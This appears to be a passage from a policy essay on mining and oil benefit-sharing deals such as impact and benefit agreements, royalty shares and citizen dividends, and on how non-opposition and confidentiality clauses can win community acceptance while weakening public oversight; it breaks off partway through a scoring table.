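# Benefit-Sharing Deals and Public Oversight: Evidence from Mining and Oil, Applied to AI Companies Offering Public Stakes

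## What benefit-sharing deals are, and how to tell legitimacy from oversight

A benefit-sharing deal is an arrangement in which a company gives the people its project affects, or the wider public, money, services, jobs or ownership connected with that project. Mining and oil companies have made such deals for decades, mostly with the communities nearest the mine or well, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have now made related offers to the public. If a town accepts a share of the proceeds from a mine upstream, what happens to its power to check what the company does to the river?

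Money from a benefit-sharing deal might pay for a town's own water scientists, or it might come in exchange for the town's promise to keep quiet. In both cases the company can truthfully report that the town supports the mine, so acceptance of a project and control over it need to be measured separately.

### The kinds of deal

The main kinds differ in who pays, who receives and who decides.

| Kind of deal | Who pays | Who receives | Who decides |
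|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty share | A government, out of what it collects from the company | A local or Indigenous government | The paying government sets the royalty rate; the two governments negotiate the share |
| Impact and benefit agreement (IBA) | The company | An Indigenous community | Company and community, in a private contract |
| Community development agreement (CDA) | The company | Communities near the project | Company and communities, in some countries under a legal duty to agree |
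| Trust fund | The company or a government | Beneficiaries, sometimes people not yet born | Trustees |
| Citizen dividend | A government or public fund | Every resident, in cash | Lawmakers or the fund set the amount; residents choose how to spend it |
| Equity | The project, out of its profits | A community, government or fund that holds shares | Shareholders, if their shares carry votes |

Royalty shares are easier to study in Canada because British Columbia and Ontario publish theirs. Darkwah, Muehlenbachs and Wheeler (2025), in *Resource Revenue-Sharing Agreements*, read more than 50 agreements under which the two provinces pass part of their resource revenue to First Nations, and found shares from 9 to 45 percent. Ontario's agreements cover whole sectors and give First Nations 45 percent of forestry revenue and 40 percent of mining revenue. British Columbia negotiates project by project.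 The Ktunaxa Nation, for example, gets 37.5 percent of the first $23 million the province collects in tax from the Elk Valley mine each year and 5 percent of anything above that. In a year when the province collects $50 million, the Nation would receive just under $10 million.

The province keeps much of the decision-making power. If it grants mining companies royalty relief, the Nation's payment shrinks too, and it is unclear whether the Nation would have any say. Ontario also restricts the money to approved purposes such as health and education. Its agreement with the Temagami First Nation bars spending any of the money on litigation, so the First Nation would need other funds to challenge a decision in court.

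In an IBA, the company pays directly and typically commits to training, jobs, environmental safeguards and community investment. In return, the community supports the project, or at least agrees not to oppose it. US SIF's *Natural Resources Case Study* (2025) counts more than 500 agreements of this kind in Canada. Hummel (2019) explains in *Behind the Curtain, Impact Benefit Agreement Transparency in Nunavut* that confidentiality clauses typically keep IBAs from public view, although those that have come to light in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, resemble public law more than private contracts in their scope. The Mining Association of Canada, an industry body, maintains that the Indigenous party usually asks for the secrecy. That may well be so, since a community can have its own reasons for keeping its price private. But Spiller, Htun and Shah (2025) point out in *Community Engagement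 and Participatory Inclusion in Mining* that secrecy also harms residents, because it gives the community's own negotiators room for corruption and removes an inexpensive remedy, publicly shaming a company that breaks its word.

CDAs serve a similar purpose elsewhere, often under legislation. Spiller and colleagues count more than 32 countries that have adopted community development requirements since the mid-1980s, including local content rules as well as agreements. Sierra Leone followed in 2022 and Ghana in 2023.

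A trust fund puts trustees between the payer and the beneficiaries, which can protect the money from both current politicians and current residents. A citizen dividend instead gives cash to everyone, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982. Unlike either of these, equity can carry a vote. At the Red Dog mine in Alaska, the Native corporation NANA owns the minerals and developed the project jointly with the mining company, and Darkwah and colleagues suggest that co-ownership may give First Nations more lasting control than revenue sharing does. But owners also bear losses and may have to pay for the clean-up. They also earn less when the mine stops, which creates a conflict of interest for any owner who might one day have to stop it.

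### How "social license" entered mining

Companies hope these deals will earn them what the industry calls a social license to operate, meaning the continuing acceptance of a project by the people it affects, as distinct from its legal permits. People usually credit the phrase to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. His *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* dates its introduction to a World Bank conference in March 1997, when mining companies were starting to deal with the political and social risks around their projects. Cooney argued that a government permit was not enough, especially in developing countries, and that a mine also needed the acceptance of local communities.

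Cooney did not coin the term. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in a Shell executive's speech of June 1996, in remarks by the head of National Australia Bank that August, and in a doctoral thesis in education whose author had probably written it by November 1995. All three people used it as if it were already familiar. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, used "social licence" while admitting that BHP had failed to understand the communities along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea.

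Early users had different ideas of what the license was for. Cooney meant something a company needs in addition to its permit. Mark Goyder, who directed an inquiry into the future of companies for Britain's Royal Society of Arts, wrote in 1993 of a plain "licence to operate" that every business obtains from the community. He warned that a dissatisfied community may decide to regulate, whereas a business that can show what it is achieving can "thus avoid regulation". A few years later, managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition of social license, found none, and wrote their own: "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

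The term "social licence" has always been vague enough to mean either going beyond what the law requires or replacing the law. By 2016 Canadians were arguing about the term in debates over oil pipelines, and some observers complained that such a vague term was undermining the legal process. "I'm sometimes praised and sometimes blamed," Cooney told The Canadian Press in *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016).

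A community can revoke a social license at any time because it is not a contract, as Spiller and colleagues stress, and this gives the company a continuing reason to behave well. Vanclay insists that although protest shows the license is missing, quiet does not show that the community has granted it. If the community signs a deal promising not to object, it can no longer revoke its acceptance without breaking a contract, and the quiet that follows is very weak evidence of what people think.

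### Two senses of legitimacy

Social scientists call this sort of acceptance legitimacy, a word with two senses that people easily confuse. In the descriptive sense, a company is legitimate if people believe it has the right to proceed, whether or not they are correct. According to *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), most recent research uses sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society.

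*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) also distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of what the organization does, and cognitive legitimacy on the organization being so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. Cash payments most directly affect the pragmatic form. A resident who supports a mine because it pays the household $2,000 a year has given it pragmatic legitimacy but may still think the mine is unjust.

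The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which it traces to Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its participants have faith in it. The normative sense concerns whether that faith is justified, and requires the use of power to meet some benchmark of acceptability. The entry is about states, but the distinction also applies fairly well to companies, since a company that can move a village or foul a river exercises power too.

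The same entry includes an objection to Weber from the political theorist David Beetham, who argued that power is legitimate when people can justify it by their own beliefs, not merely because they believe it is legitimate. Suppose townspeople approve of the mine and also think that no company may secretly poison a river. If the company is doing so, it violates their standards even though they believe it is legitimate, and a survey would measure only that belief. A purely normative concept, however, explains little about how people come to accept anything. The descriptive sense is therefore the workable one for studying how payments affect people's attitudes, as long as nobody mistakes a high approval rating for a justification.

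Another reason to distinguish acceptance from control is that acceptance can weaken control. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan observed in 1977 that legitimacy protects an organization "from having its conduct questioned". Meyer and a colleague later wrote that a completely legitimate organization "would be one about which no question could be raised". In practice acceptance and control can coexist, provided someone keeps the controls in place. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of a long-established food company that shoppers take for granted while government inspectors keep checking it.

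### Accountability, oversight and the four questions

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public officials in the European Union, but his definition applies equally well to a mining company answering to a regulator, a court or a town council.

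Each part of the definition excludes something that companies like to offer. Publishing an environmental report online provides transparency, which a forum needs, but the company isn't explaining itself to anyone in particular. Holding a public meeting before the mine opens allows participation, but the people who attend can't judge what the company does later. A liaison committee may look more promising because it can ask questions, but it does not meet Bovens's definition if the company can never face consequences for bad answers.

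Scholars disagree about that last requirement, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information", but he sensibly relaxes this to "consequences", which can include a fine, a veto or bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a problem and a parliament can act on it. The obligation need not come from a statute either, since Bovens allows for duties that actors take on voluntarily. A benefit-sharing deal can therefore create accountability if the parties write it that way.

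Oversight, as used from here on, is accountability in operation, with two additions. Bovens's accountability looks backward, to conduct that has already happened. With a mine that is often too late, because an explanation is of little use to the village below a waste dam that has burst. Oversight therefore includes powers to object and to stop things in advance, some of which Bovens would file under control or participation. It also requires that whoever holds the powers does not depend on the company. The test of any deal is then to ask, once the parties have signed:

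1. Who can get information, including information the company would rather keep?
2. Who can object, and what do they lose by objecting?
3. Who can compel the company to act, or stop it?
4. Does that person or body depend on the payer?

It helps to go through the list separately for each forum, because a deal may limit the town council's powers and leave the environment ministry's unchanged. Dependence also comes in degrees. A monitor is in a weaker position if the company renews its budget every year than if the money has already been set aside, and a ministry funded by royalties may depend on the mine without having signed any agreement. The answers also need a baseline, because substitution occurs when a deal leaves the public with less oversight than it had or would otherwise have gained. The second kind of loss is hard to see because the missing rule never existed.

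Two hypothetical deals show how a deal can win a community's acceptance without giving it oversight. A company plans a copper mine above a town of 2,000 people and will spend $40 million to get the town's agreement. Under the cash deal, every resident receives $20,000 on signing. Under the monitor deal, every resident receives $18,000 ($36 million in total), and the other $4 million goes into a trust that runs a water-testing office for twenty years, at $200,000 a year before interest.

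| | Cash deal | Monitor deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get information? | The company tests the river and keeps the results | The testing office takes its own samples and publishes them |
| Who can object? | Residents, but a lawsuit means repaying the money | Any resident, at no cost |
| Who can compel or stop? | Nobody in the town | An arbitrator, who can halt discharges above a fixed limit |
| Does that body depend on the payer? | There is no such body | No: the trust already holds the budget, and the council appoints the staff |

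If both towns are surveyed a year later, approval of the mine may well be higher under the cash deal, say 80 percent compared with 65 percent under the monitor deal. Residents with the cash deal are $2,000 better off and have heard nothing bad about the river, while residents with the testing office have been reading its results, some of them unwelcome. A company that looked only at the approval figures would conclude that it had wasted $4 million on scientists.

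The cash deal might still be tolerable if a competent ministry were inspecting the river anyway. Without those inspections, people would first learn of a leak when they found dead fish. The list therefore has to cover more than the signatories.

### Why comparing towns can mislead

Benefit-sharing deals are hard to study because they aren't assigned at random. The way communities come to sign them makes simple comparisons between communities with and without deals misleading.

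Ontario officials told Darkwah and colleagues that First Nations in litigation with the Crown put off signing any revenue-sharing agreement until the case is over, and that others opt out because they lack the staff to spend the money or report on it. Thirty-five Nations signed the province's mining agreement and many did not. If a researcher found that signatories sue the government less often, part of the difference would be due to Nations already in litigation putting off signing. Darkwah and colleagues also list the agreements' effects on income, population and other government transfers as open questions.

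The bias can also run the other way. Spiller and colleagues draw on work by the political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, who found that the outcomes of negotiated agreements depend more on how far the community has mobilized politically than on flaws in the agreements or differences in the law. Mobilized communities are also more likely to insist on independent monitors, whether or not they sign a deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of 100 communities are well organized, and that 80 percent of the organized communities and 20 percent of the others get an independent monitor regardless of whether they sign. If 40 organized communities and 10 others sign, 34 of the 50 signatories (68 percent) will have monitors, compared with 16 of the 50 non-signatories (32 percent), a gap of 36 points even though the deals have no effect.

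Confidentiality also distorts the evidence, because researchers study the published agreements and there is no reason to think these resemble the rest.

Contract terms can be stronger evidence. If a contract forbids lawsuits, no comparison group is needed to show that the community has given up a legal power. It is harder to tell whether the community would ever have used that power. The better studies approach this question by examining money that arrived for reasons unrelated to the recipients, such as a jump in the oil price, or by following the same community before and after a change it did not choose.

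## Whether money wins acceptance

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from surveys, which share the problem just described. Surveys can still show what people mean when they accept a mine, and which of their other opinions correlate with acceptance.

The consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who tried to make the social license something companies could measure, describe four levels. At the lowest, the community withholds or withdraws the license. At the second, acceptance, people tolerate the project once they see it as legitimate. At the third, approval, they support it once the company is also credible, which it becomes by negotiating formally and agreeing on who is responsible for what. At the highest, identification, residents feel that the project is partly theirs. Identification requires trust, which comes from working together and sharing risks.

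A cash payment seems best suited to moving a town from the first level to the second. A town can reach any level without anyone having the power to stop the mine, and a town that identifies with its mine may be the least inclined to inspect it. The scale also treats the community as one group. Some researchers prefer to think of separate licenses from different groups, since the town beside the pit may approve of a mine that farmers downstream reject.

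### What acceptance depends on

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed residents of an Australian mining region over time. They used path analysis, which estimates how far one thing affects another through a third. Three things affected acceptance of the mine by changing how much residents trusted the company: the mine's strain on social infrastructure, the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and whether they thought the company treated them fairly in its dealings (procedural fairness). Residents who had good experiences with the company trusted it more, and those who trusted it were more willing to accept the mine.

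None of the three is a payment, although money can help with the first, for example by paying for a new clinic in a town that has outgrown its old one. These results suggest that a company that pays generously but ignores complaints neglects much of what earns acceptance.

The following year Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, in *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, brought benefits into the model. They surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile about three things:

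- distributional fairness, or whether people think the benefits of mining are shared fairly;
- procedural fairness, or whether they think the industry deals fairly with society;
- confidence in governance, or whether they think the laws and authorities around mining can be relied on.

Each of the three factors affected acceptance directly, and indirectly by raising trust in the industry. Their relative weight differed between the countries, so there is no general rule for how much a fairer share of the money matters compared with a stronger regulator. People rated all three fairly low in every country.

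*Chinese attitudes towards mining*, a study led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that the strongest positive predictor of acceptance in China was general economic benefit, meaning financial gains for the respondent, the family and the average Chinese person. Jobs and community benefits came next, followed by regional infrastructure. Environmental damage was the strongest negative predictor. People in mining regions were the most accepting, but respondents everywhere thought the benefits were unfairly distributed. How fairly people think the money is divided therefore matters, as well as how much they receive.

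The governance result is the most relevant to oversight. People who believe that the authorities can control the industry are more willing to accept it, so a company that weakens its regulator may damage its own standing. This result also complicates the earlier example of the two copper towns, where the town with an independent testing office approved of the mine less than the town that took only cash. The testing office could instead raise approval if residents valued having someone check the river and the results were mostly good.

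These results are only correlations between answers that the same people gave in the same survey. Someone who already likes mining, perhaps because a relative works at the mine, will probably rate the company, the regulator and the division of benefits highly. The researchers' model also assumes that fairness leads to trust and trust leads to acceptance. Following people over time, as Moffat and Zhang did, helps to establish the order of events but doesn't remove the influence of factors such as a relative's job.

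The other reason is that the surveys measured confidence in regulation, which can differ from its strength. A ministry that advertises well but inspects nothing could produce the same survey answers as a strict one. If a company can raise confidence cheaply through publicity, it gains acceptance without undergoing inspections.

More recent figures suggest that people can value mining without particularly trusting the companies. CSIRO (2024) surveyed 6,448 Australians and found that the average trust score had risen from 2.8 in 2014 to 3.1, which it considers a substantive improvement, though still to a modest level. While 72 percent believed that mining would support Australia's future prosperity, 61 percent agreed that it harms the environment, and nearly a third wanted Australia to mine less even if that delayed the move to net zero emissions.

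### When an offer of money backfires

In the early 1990s, the village of Wolfenschiessen was one candidate site for burying Switzerland's nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed its residents for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Interviewers asked whether people would accept the site, then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community.

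Acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent of the 305 people surveyed. *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post on the study, also reports a second survey, of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The amount offered, up to $8,700 per person, made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this the crowding-out of intrinsic motivation. Many residents didn't want the waste nearby but felt that, as citizens, they ought to take it, since the country had to put it somewhere. Once parliament offered to pay, residents considered whether the deal was worth it to them personally, and many decided it wasn't.

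This account does not easily explain why the amount offered made no difference. Suppose a resident would pay $5,000 to keep the site away but accepts it out of a sense of duty worth $6,000 to them. If an offer of $2,000 removed that sense of duty, the resident would oppose the site, because the money would not cover the $5,000 cost. An offer of $8,700 should win the resident back. If larger offers win nobody back, then either people have very large costs in mind or the offer itself puts them off.

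One rival explanation is that people treat the payment as a warning and infer a greater danger from a larger sum. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of this kind in 2003, in which the party making the offer knows more than the party receiving it. The economist Bolle contrasts their model, in which a higher price indicates a lower value, with a simpler one in which people take the price as a sign that the activity is worth more. In the simpler model, a payment can raise or lower willingness, depending on how people valued the activity beforehand. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the warning explanation by asking residents directly, and only 6 percent saw a close link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. This is evidence against the explanation, although people may not recognize every inference they make.

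The other rival explanation is that people hear the offer as a bribe. In a related 1996 paper with Reiner Eichenberger, the two economists reported that 83 percent of those who refused the money said they could not be bribed. This fits the finding that larger sums made little difference, since a bigger bribe is no less insulting. It also overlaps with their own explanation, because only someone who sees the decision as a civic one would feel bribed.

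The explanations call for different remedies, and larger payments would help with neither problem. If people take the payment as a warning, independent information about the risk should help. If they feel bribed, the company would do better to offer something shared, such as a clinic, or to leave money out until after the community has decided.

The Swiss result may not apply well to mining. Respondents answered a hypothetical question, without negotiating or signing anything, about a public facility that the whole country needed. Few people feel a civic duty to host a private company's gold mine, so a payment has less duty to crowd out. Residents may also think they are owed a share of the profits, as the Chinese respondents seemed to. Payment is probably most likely to backfire where a community is willing to bear a burden for the common good and the payment makes accepting it look like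 a sale.

### What money does to conflict

Protest is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it takes more effort and can be risky. In *Concession Stands*, Christensen (2018) compared African localities before and after commercial mining began and found that the probability of a protest or riot roughly doubled, while rebel activity didn't increase. Protest also became more likely when the world price of the mineral rose. Villages don't set world prices, so this result is less exposed to the problem of communities choosing their own deals.

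Christensen found that the usual explanations, including environmental harm, migration into the area, inequality and poor governance, did little to predict where and when people protested. An explanation that labor economists have long used for strikes fit better. The company knows what the mine is worth and the community doesn't, so the community sometimes expects too much, particularly when prices are high.

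Suppose a mine earns either $100 million or $40 million a year, and the villagers think a quarter of that would be a fair share. When prices rise, they ask for $25 million. The company replies that its costs have risen too, that it earns only $40 million, and that it can offer $10 million. This may be true, but a company earning $100 million would have reason to say the same. The villagers can find out by blocking the road, because a mine that earns more loses more each week the road is closed, so its owner will give in sooner. If they could read reliable accounts, they could learn what the mine earns without a blockade. Consistent with this, Christensen found that transparency weakens the link between prices and protest.

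On this account, a company might reduce conflict more by publishing its accounts than by raising its offer. Publishing them also gives the public one of the powers that make up oversight. Raising the offer while keeping the accounts closed may even convince people that the company could pay more.

Peruvian law gives regional and local governments in mining areas half of the income tax that mining companies pay. When mineral prices boomed in the 2000s, some of these transfers grew ten- or twelvefold within two or three years. The national government also encouraged mining companies to take a more active part in local affairs. Arellano-Yanguas (2011), in *Aggravating the Resource Curse*, combined statistics with fieldwork and found that these policies made local political conflicts worse.

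Part of the reason was that weak local governments suddenly had large sums to fight over. In an earlier working paper, Arellano-Yanguas described conflicts among local governments, companies and activists that none could easily resolve, while officials wasted much of the new revenue. The central government was a poor mediator because its environmental regulation was weak and many people suspected it of colluding with the companies, a suspicion the transfers did not address.

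Orihuela, Pérez and Huaroto (2019), in *Do Fiscal Windfalls Increase Mining Conflicts?*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and answered their own question with "Not Always". They object to researchers who treat a result from one place and time as a general law. So Peru shows that a windfall can fail to buy peace and can sometimes do the opposite, but other windfalls need not have the same effect. (Whether windfalls also make citizens less watchful of their government is a separate question, which researchers have tested with experiments on taxes and transfers.)

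How companies hand out the money also matters. *Buying stability* (Amengual 2018) examines mining companies in Bolivia that wanted local support to avoid conflict. Some widened access to public goods, services and economic opportunities, while others relied on clientelism, giving selected people favors in return for support. *The Local Politics of Mining in Bolivia*, a conference paper, compares four privately owned mines. At two, the companies tried to build stable negotiating relationships with community organizations, and their efforts to avoid trouble ended up funding public goods and a more varied local economy. At the other two, the companies negotiated in ways that deepened existing divisions and set local groups against one another.

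All four companies had the same motive, so good intentions don't explain the difference. The difference came partly from whether a community organization could negotiate for the whole population, which agrees with O'Faircheallaigh's finding that political mobilization matters. However, protest counts may not distinguish a town whose leaders the company has secretly paid off from one that got a new school.

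Political institutions also affect whether communities accept mining. In *The Politics of Extractivism*, Bornschier and Vogt (2024) examine separately how anti-mining protests in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru start and how long they last. They reason that communities begin protesting to make their grievances known to political decision-makers, and they link the protests' persistence to how political institutions respond. Company payments don't replace a government response to those grievances.

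### Why companies pay

Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, examined 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts around mines and interviewed 45 people, mostly from mining and oil companies. Protesters blockaded the project in 25 cases, people died in 21, and the project was suspended or abandoned in 15.

Delay was the most frequent cost. Several interviewees said that a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million for each week that conflict holds up production. The published accounts of one Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay added $750 million in costs, supported that figure. In another dispute, the loss of a few power lines stopped an entire operation at a cost of $750,000 a day. Conflict also took up senior managers' time. Some estimated that more than 80 percent of their time went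 to sites producing a tenth or less of their company's income.

Some of these numbers come from community relations staff, who have an incentive to estimate high because a larger figure helps them argue for a bigger budget. They told Franks and colleagues that they need to speak the "language of costs" to get a hearing from management. The 50 cases are also not typical of mines, because the researchers chose conflicts that were already well documented. But even if the true weekly figure were half the estimate, avoiding a three-month blockade would still save about $130 million, enough to pay for a generous community agreement.

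Companies can avoid conflict by causing less harm or by compensating people for it, and compensation is often cheaper. At Quellaveco, a copper project in southern Peru, farmers feared for their water and opposed a plan to permanently divert the region's main river. After long talks, the mining company Anglo American agreed to use other sources of water and to restore the river when mining ended. The redesign raised the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. If delay costs $20 million a week, the extra $1.7 billion equals the cost of 85 weeks of delay. If the company could have settled the dispute with $200 million in payments instead, it would have saved $1.5 billion, but the river would have been permanently diverted.

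Timing affects how companies respond to community conflict. Franks and colleagues found that companies are more likely to withdraw or consider a fundamental redesign when conflict occurs early in a project. After a company has invested its money and begun to earn revenue, it tends to adapt the design or add social programs. Those programs compensate people for the damage without reducing it. Companies may also learn to budget for conflict. One project's construction budget included a 50 percent margin for delays caused by community conflict.

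Franks and colleagues also found that the issues protesters raise can differ from those underlying a dispute. Pollution and access to natural resources were the most common stated issues, while the division of benefits was among the most common underlying ones. This partly reconciles their findings with Christensen's, who found that environmental harm did little to predict protest. In Peru, protest movements used environmental language to unite groups with very different economic interests. But protesters do not always want money. At Minas Conga, in northern Peru, months of protest led to the suspension of a project that would have destroyed or transformed four mountain lagoons.

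### What the social license requires of a company

The best-known criticism of the social license starts from the company's motive. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, trace its rise to *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on the future of the mining industry. Vanclay notes that the phrase featured prominently in the report, which described the industry as feeling distrusted and under threat. In Owen and Kemp's reading, companies adopted the social license to respond to opposition and keep the industry viable, which makes it a form of risk management.

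If the aim is to avoid opposition, a company has succeeded when nobody is protesting. No document lists the terms of a social license, so the company need not define what it owes the community or what happens if it falls short. Owen and Kemp concede that the idea has raised the profile of social issues inside the industry, but their main complaint is that it has produced no shared plan for development and no way to restore affected communities' confidence. On this view, a company can learn from contention over the license how much trouble it is in, but very little about its duties.

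*The Normativity of Social Licence* adds that comparing community approval to a real license doesn't give it a license's authority, so a community's acceptance of a project still doesn't establish that the project is justified.

Defenders can reply that the vagueness works in the community's favor. A permit fixes a company's duties when the ministry signs it, whereas people can raise their expectations of a social license as they learn more. Dumbrell and colleagues note that people may refuse a social license to a company that has only met minimum regulations they consider too lax. Franks and colleagues see conflict as a kind of regulator, because government regulation often fails in practice and companies become more willing to reduce harm once they see what conflict costs them. Moffat and Zhang's results also suggest that a company can't secure acceptance just by keeping people quiet, since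 fair treatment and trust matter so much.

The defenders are right that communities have won real changes this way, but the defenders' strongest cases also involved public authorities. At Quellaveco, a newly elected regional government brought the parties together. In Orissa, India, protests against a bauxite mine owned by a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources led the government to revoke the project's environmental permits in 2010. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that mining could proceed only if the village councils in the area supported it. All twelve voted against it, and the ruling kept the company from going ahead by making a better offer to somebody else.

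## What communities give up when they sign

The village councils in Orissa could refuse the bauxite mine because a court had given them the decision. Few communities have that power when a mining company arrives with an offer, and signing an agreement can reduce the powers they do have. An IBA is a contract, so a court can hold the company to its promises and the community to its own, which sometimes include staying silent.

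### Payments, jobs and environmental terms

Agreements pay communities mainly through a fixed annual sum, a share of the value of what the mine produces (a royalty), or a share of its profit. The choice affects what a community needs to know about the mine and what it loses if the mine slows down. A hypothetical mine that sells $600 million of ore a year and spends $500 million producing it could pay the community a fixed $5 million, a 1 percent royalty worth $6 million, or 5 percent of its profit, worth $5 million.

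A community can check a fixed payment by looking at its bank account, but it needs reliable production figures to check a royalty and the company's full accounts to check a profit share. A contract that includes a right to audit those accounts therefore gives the community more power to get information. But the more closely its income follows profit, the more money it loses by insisting on safeguards. Suppose the community asks for a water-treatment plant that adds $20 million a year to the mine's costs. The fixed payment and the royalty stay the same, while a 5% profit share falls by $1 million. If a court stops the mine for a month and the costs continue, the royalty falls by $500,000 and the profit share falls by half.

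Shares can create a similar interest before the mine opens. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes an agreement that paid an Aboriginal group in company shares, half of them when the government granted the mining lease. A group paid this way has a reason to want the lease approved.

Promises of jobs vary widely. *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry* (O'Faircheallaigh 2004) found that some Australian agreements contain little more than a general statement that the company intends to employ Aboriginal people, while others set hiring targets and create specific numbers of apprenticeships. *Social Equity and Large Mining Projects* (O'Faircheallaigh 2015) describes agreements in Australia and the United States under which a company that misses its target must pay a set amount into a trust for training or new local businesses. This gives the community some power to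 enforce the promise without going to court. Jobs can also make it harder for a community to object. O'Faircheallaigh knows of a Canadian community that let a problem with its payments pass because several major local employers depended on contracts from the project.

Environmental terms can add the most to oversight, though in weak agreements the company only promises to obey laws that already bind it. Several recent Australian agreements require the company to give the community every environmental report it files with regulators, and to pay for inspections by experts whom the community chooses and who report to it. Independent bodies also monitor the Ekati and Diavik diamond mines in Canada. A few agreements also let a community that fears imminent damage make the company suspend operations until independent experts have assessed the risk. O'Faircheallaigh expects this power to work even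 if communities never use it, because a company that could lose weeks of production will be more careful.

### Confidentiality

Companies usually insist on keeping agreements secret, and sometimes even members of the signing community cannot see the terms, according to *Privatizing Consent*, Levitan and Cameron's study of IBAs in northern Canada. Secrecy also keeps information from people whose job is to protect the community's interests. Marrell (2025) told an Australian law reform inquiry that heritage consultants cannot always see the agreements that govern a site, including the sections on how to survey it. Klein notes in *EIA and IBAs* that in northern Canada the contents of these agreements are not part of the evidence in environmental assessments, which are supposed to be public.

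Secrecy also weakens communities in negotiations, because they cannot find out what others received. Stewart, Tehan and Boulot (2015) found that Australian law requires little or no disclosure of resource payments and that most parties choose not to disclose them. Among agreements made under the same law, O'Faircheallaigh found payments equivalent to royalties of 0.001 to 0.5 percent. For a mine that produces $400 million a year, those rates would amount to $4,000 and $2 million a year. A community offered $4,000 would presumably ask for more if it knew that another was receiving $2 million.

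One reason communities themselves want secrecy is fear that the government will cut their welfare payments. After Indigenous groups signed IBAs for the Ekati mine, the government of the Northwest Territories began reducing welfare payments in the signatory communities. After nearly ten years of protest, it let people receive up to $1,200 in IBA money without losing benefits. A community that hides its payments may therefore be protecting its poorest members. This is a good reason to hide who received how much, but not to hide environmental terms. O'Faircheallaigh argues that the parties could release a great deal of information without harming either side.

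### Non-opposition and dispute resolution

A non-opposition clause directly removes a community's power to object. Levitan and Cameron report that companies frequently negotiate terms that prohibit public criticism of the company and any form of protest against the mine. Some terms restrict more than opposition to the mine. Levitan and Cameron quote published advice that developers should have Indigenous groups without a settled land claim promise not to advance any claim that would impede the project.

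O'Faircheallaigh has observed that Indigenous groups historically had two powerful ways to influence projects. They could take part in hearings, lawsuits and direct action, or embarrass the government through the media. Typical IBA clauses limit or prohibit both. Caine and Krogman's *Powerful or Just Plain Power-Full?* (2010) analyzes IBAs using the sociologist Steven Lukes's three dimensions of power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want. A company that outbids its critics wins an open dispute, while a non-opposition clause keeps later disputes off the agenda, which is harder for outsiders to notice because nothing visible happens.

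Some agreements bar a community from voicing concerns even when new information appears, which Caine and Krogman call a "gag order". A mine may operate for thirty years, and the community signs before most of the evidence about its effects exists. If tests in year eight find arsenic in the river, the community is still bound by the promise of silence it made in year one. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a community that cannot reveal its terms has trouble recruiting allies.

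The clause can also bind people who never agreed to it. In Nunavut, opponents of a proposed uranium mine faced the argument that the corporation representing Inuit under their land claim was contractually obliged to support the project. Some of the Inuit the corporation represents disagreed, and the environmental assessment was still under way.

Dispute resolution determines whether a community can use the powers it has on paper. O'Faircheallaigh recommends that people with the authority to settle problems deal with them as soon as they arise, and try informal mediation if that fails. Lawyers often insert standard clauses late in the negotiations instead. A promise to hire fifty local people is easier to enforce than a promise to use "best endeavours" to hire them, because a breach is easier to prove. In a review of 40 Australian and Canadian agreements, he found only one with penalties for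 breaking specific commitments and seven that set aside any resources for carrying the agreement out. Half had no provision for a formal review. Many communities gave up lawsuits in return for the company's promises, and enforcing those promises would require an expensive lawsuit against a source of their income.

### What governments do with a signature

In Canada, the Crown (the federal or provincial government) must consult Indigenous peoples and accommodate their interests when a project may infringe their rights. It can delegate parts of the procedure to a company, but not the duty itself. Levitan and Cameron interviewed officials, lawyers, consultants and Indigenous leaders, many of whom said governments nevertheless treat a signed impact and benefit agreement (IBA) as proof that they have met the duty. One consultant said a signature lets the Crown "sort of wash its hands".

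Some companies add a term under which the IBA satisfies the Crown's duty. Levitan and Cameron doubt that a court would accept this, but the term may still influence an official who wants to approve a project. A senior federal official conceded that if IBAs are to count toward the duty, "then we need to know what's in them". Confidentiality clauses prevent officials from finding out. A government may therefore rely on a community's consent without knowing what the community agreed to, what it received, or whether it can still complain.

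### How O'Faircheallaigh scored the agreements

O'Faircheallaigh developed a scale that rates the environmental provisions of agreements by how much influence they give Indigenous people. It runs from a negative score to 6. The right-hand column relates each step to the powers that make up oversight.

| Score | What the agreement provides | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Minus | Limits on the community's existing rights | Removes powers, usually the power to object |
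| 0 | Nothing | None |
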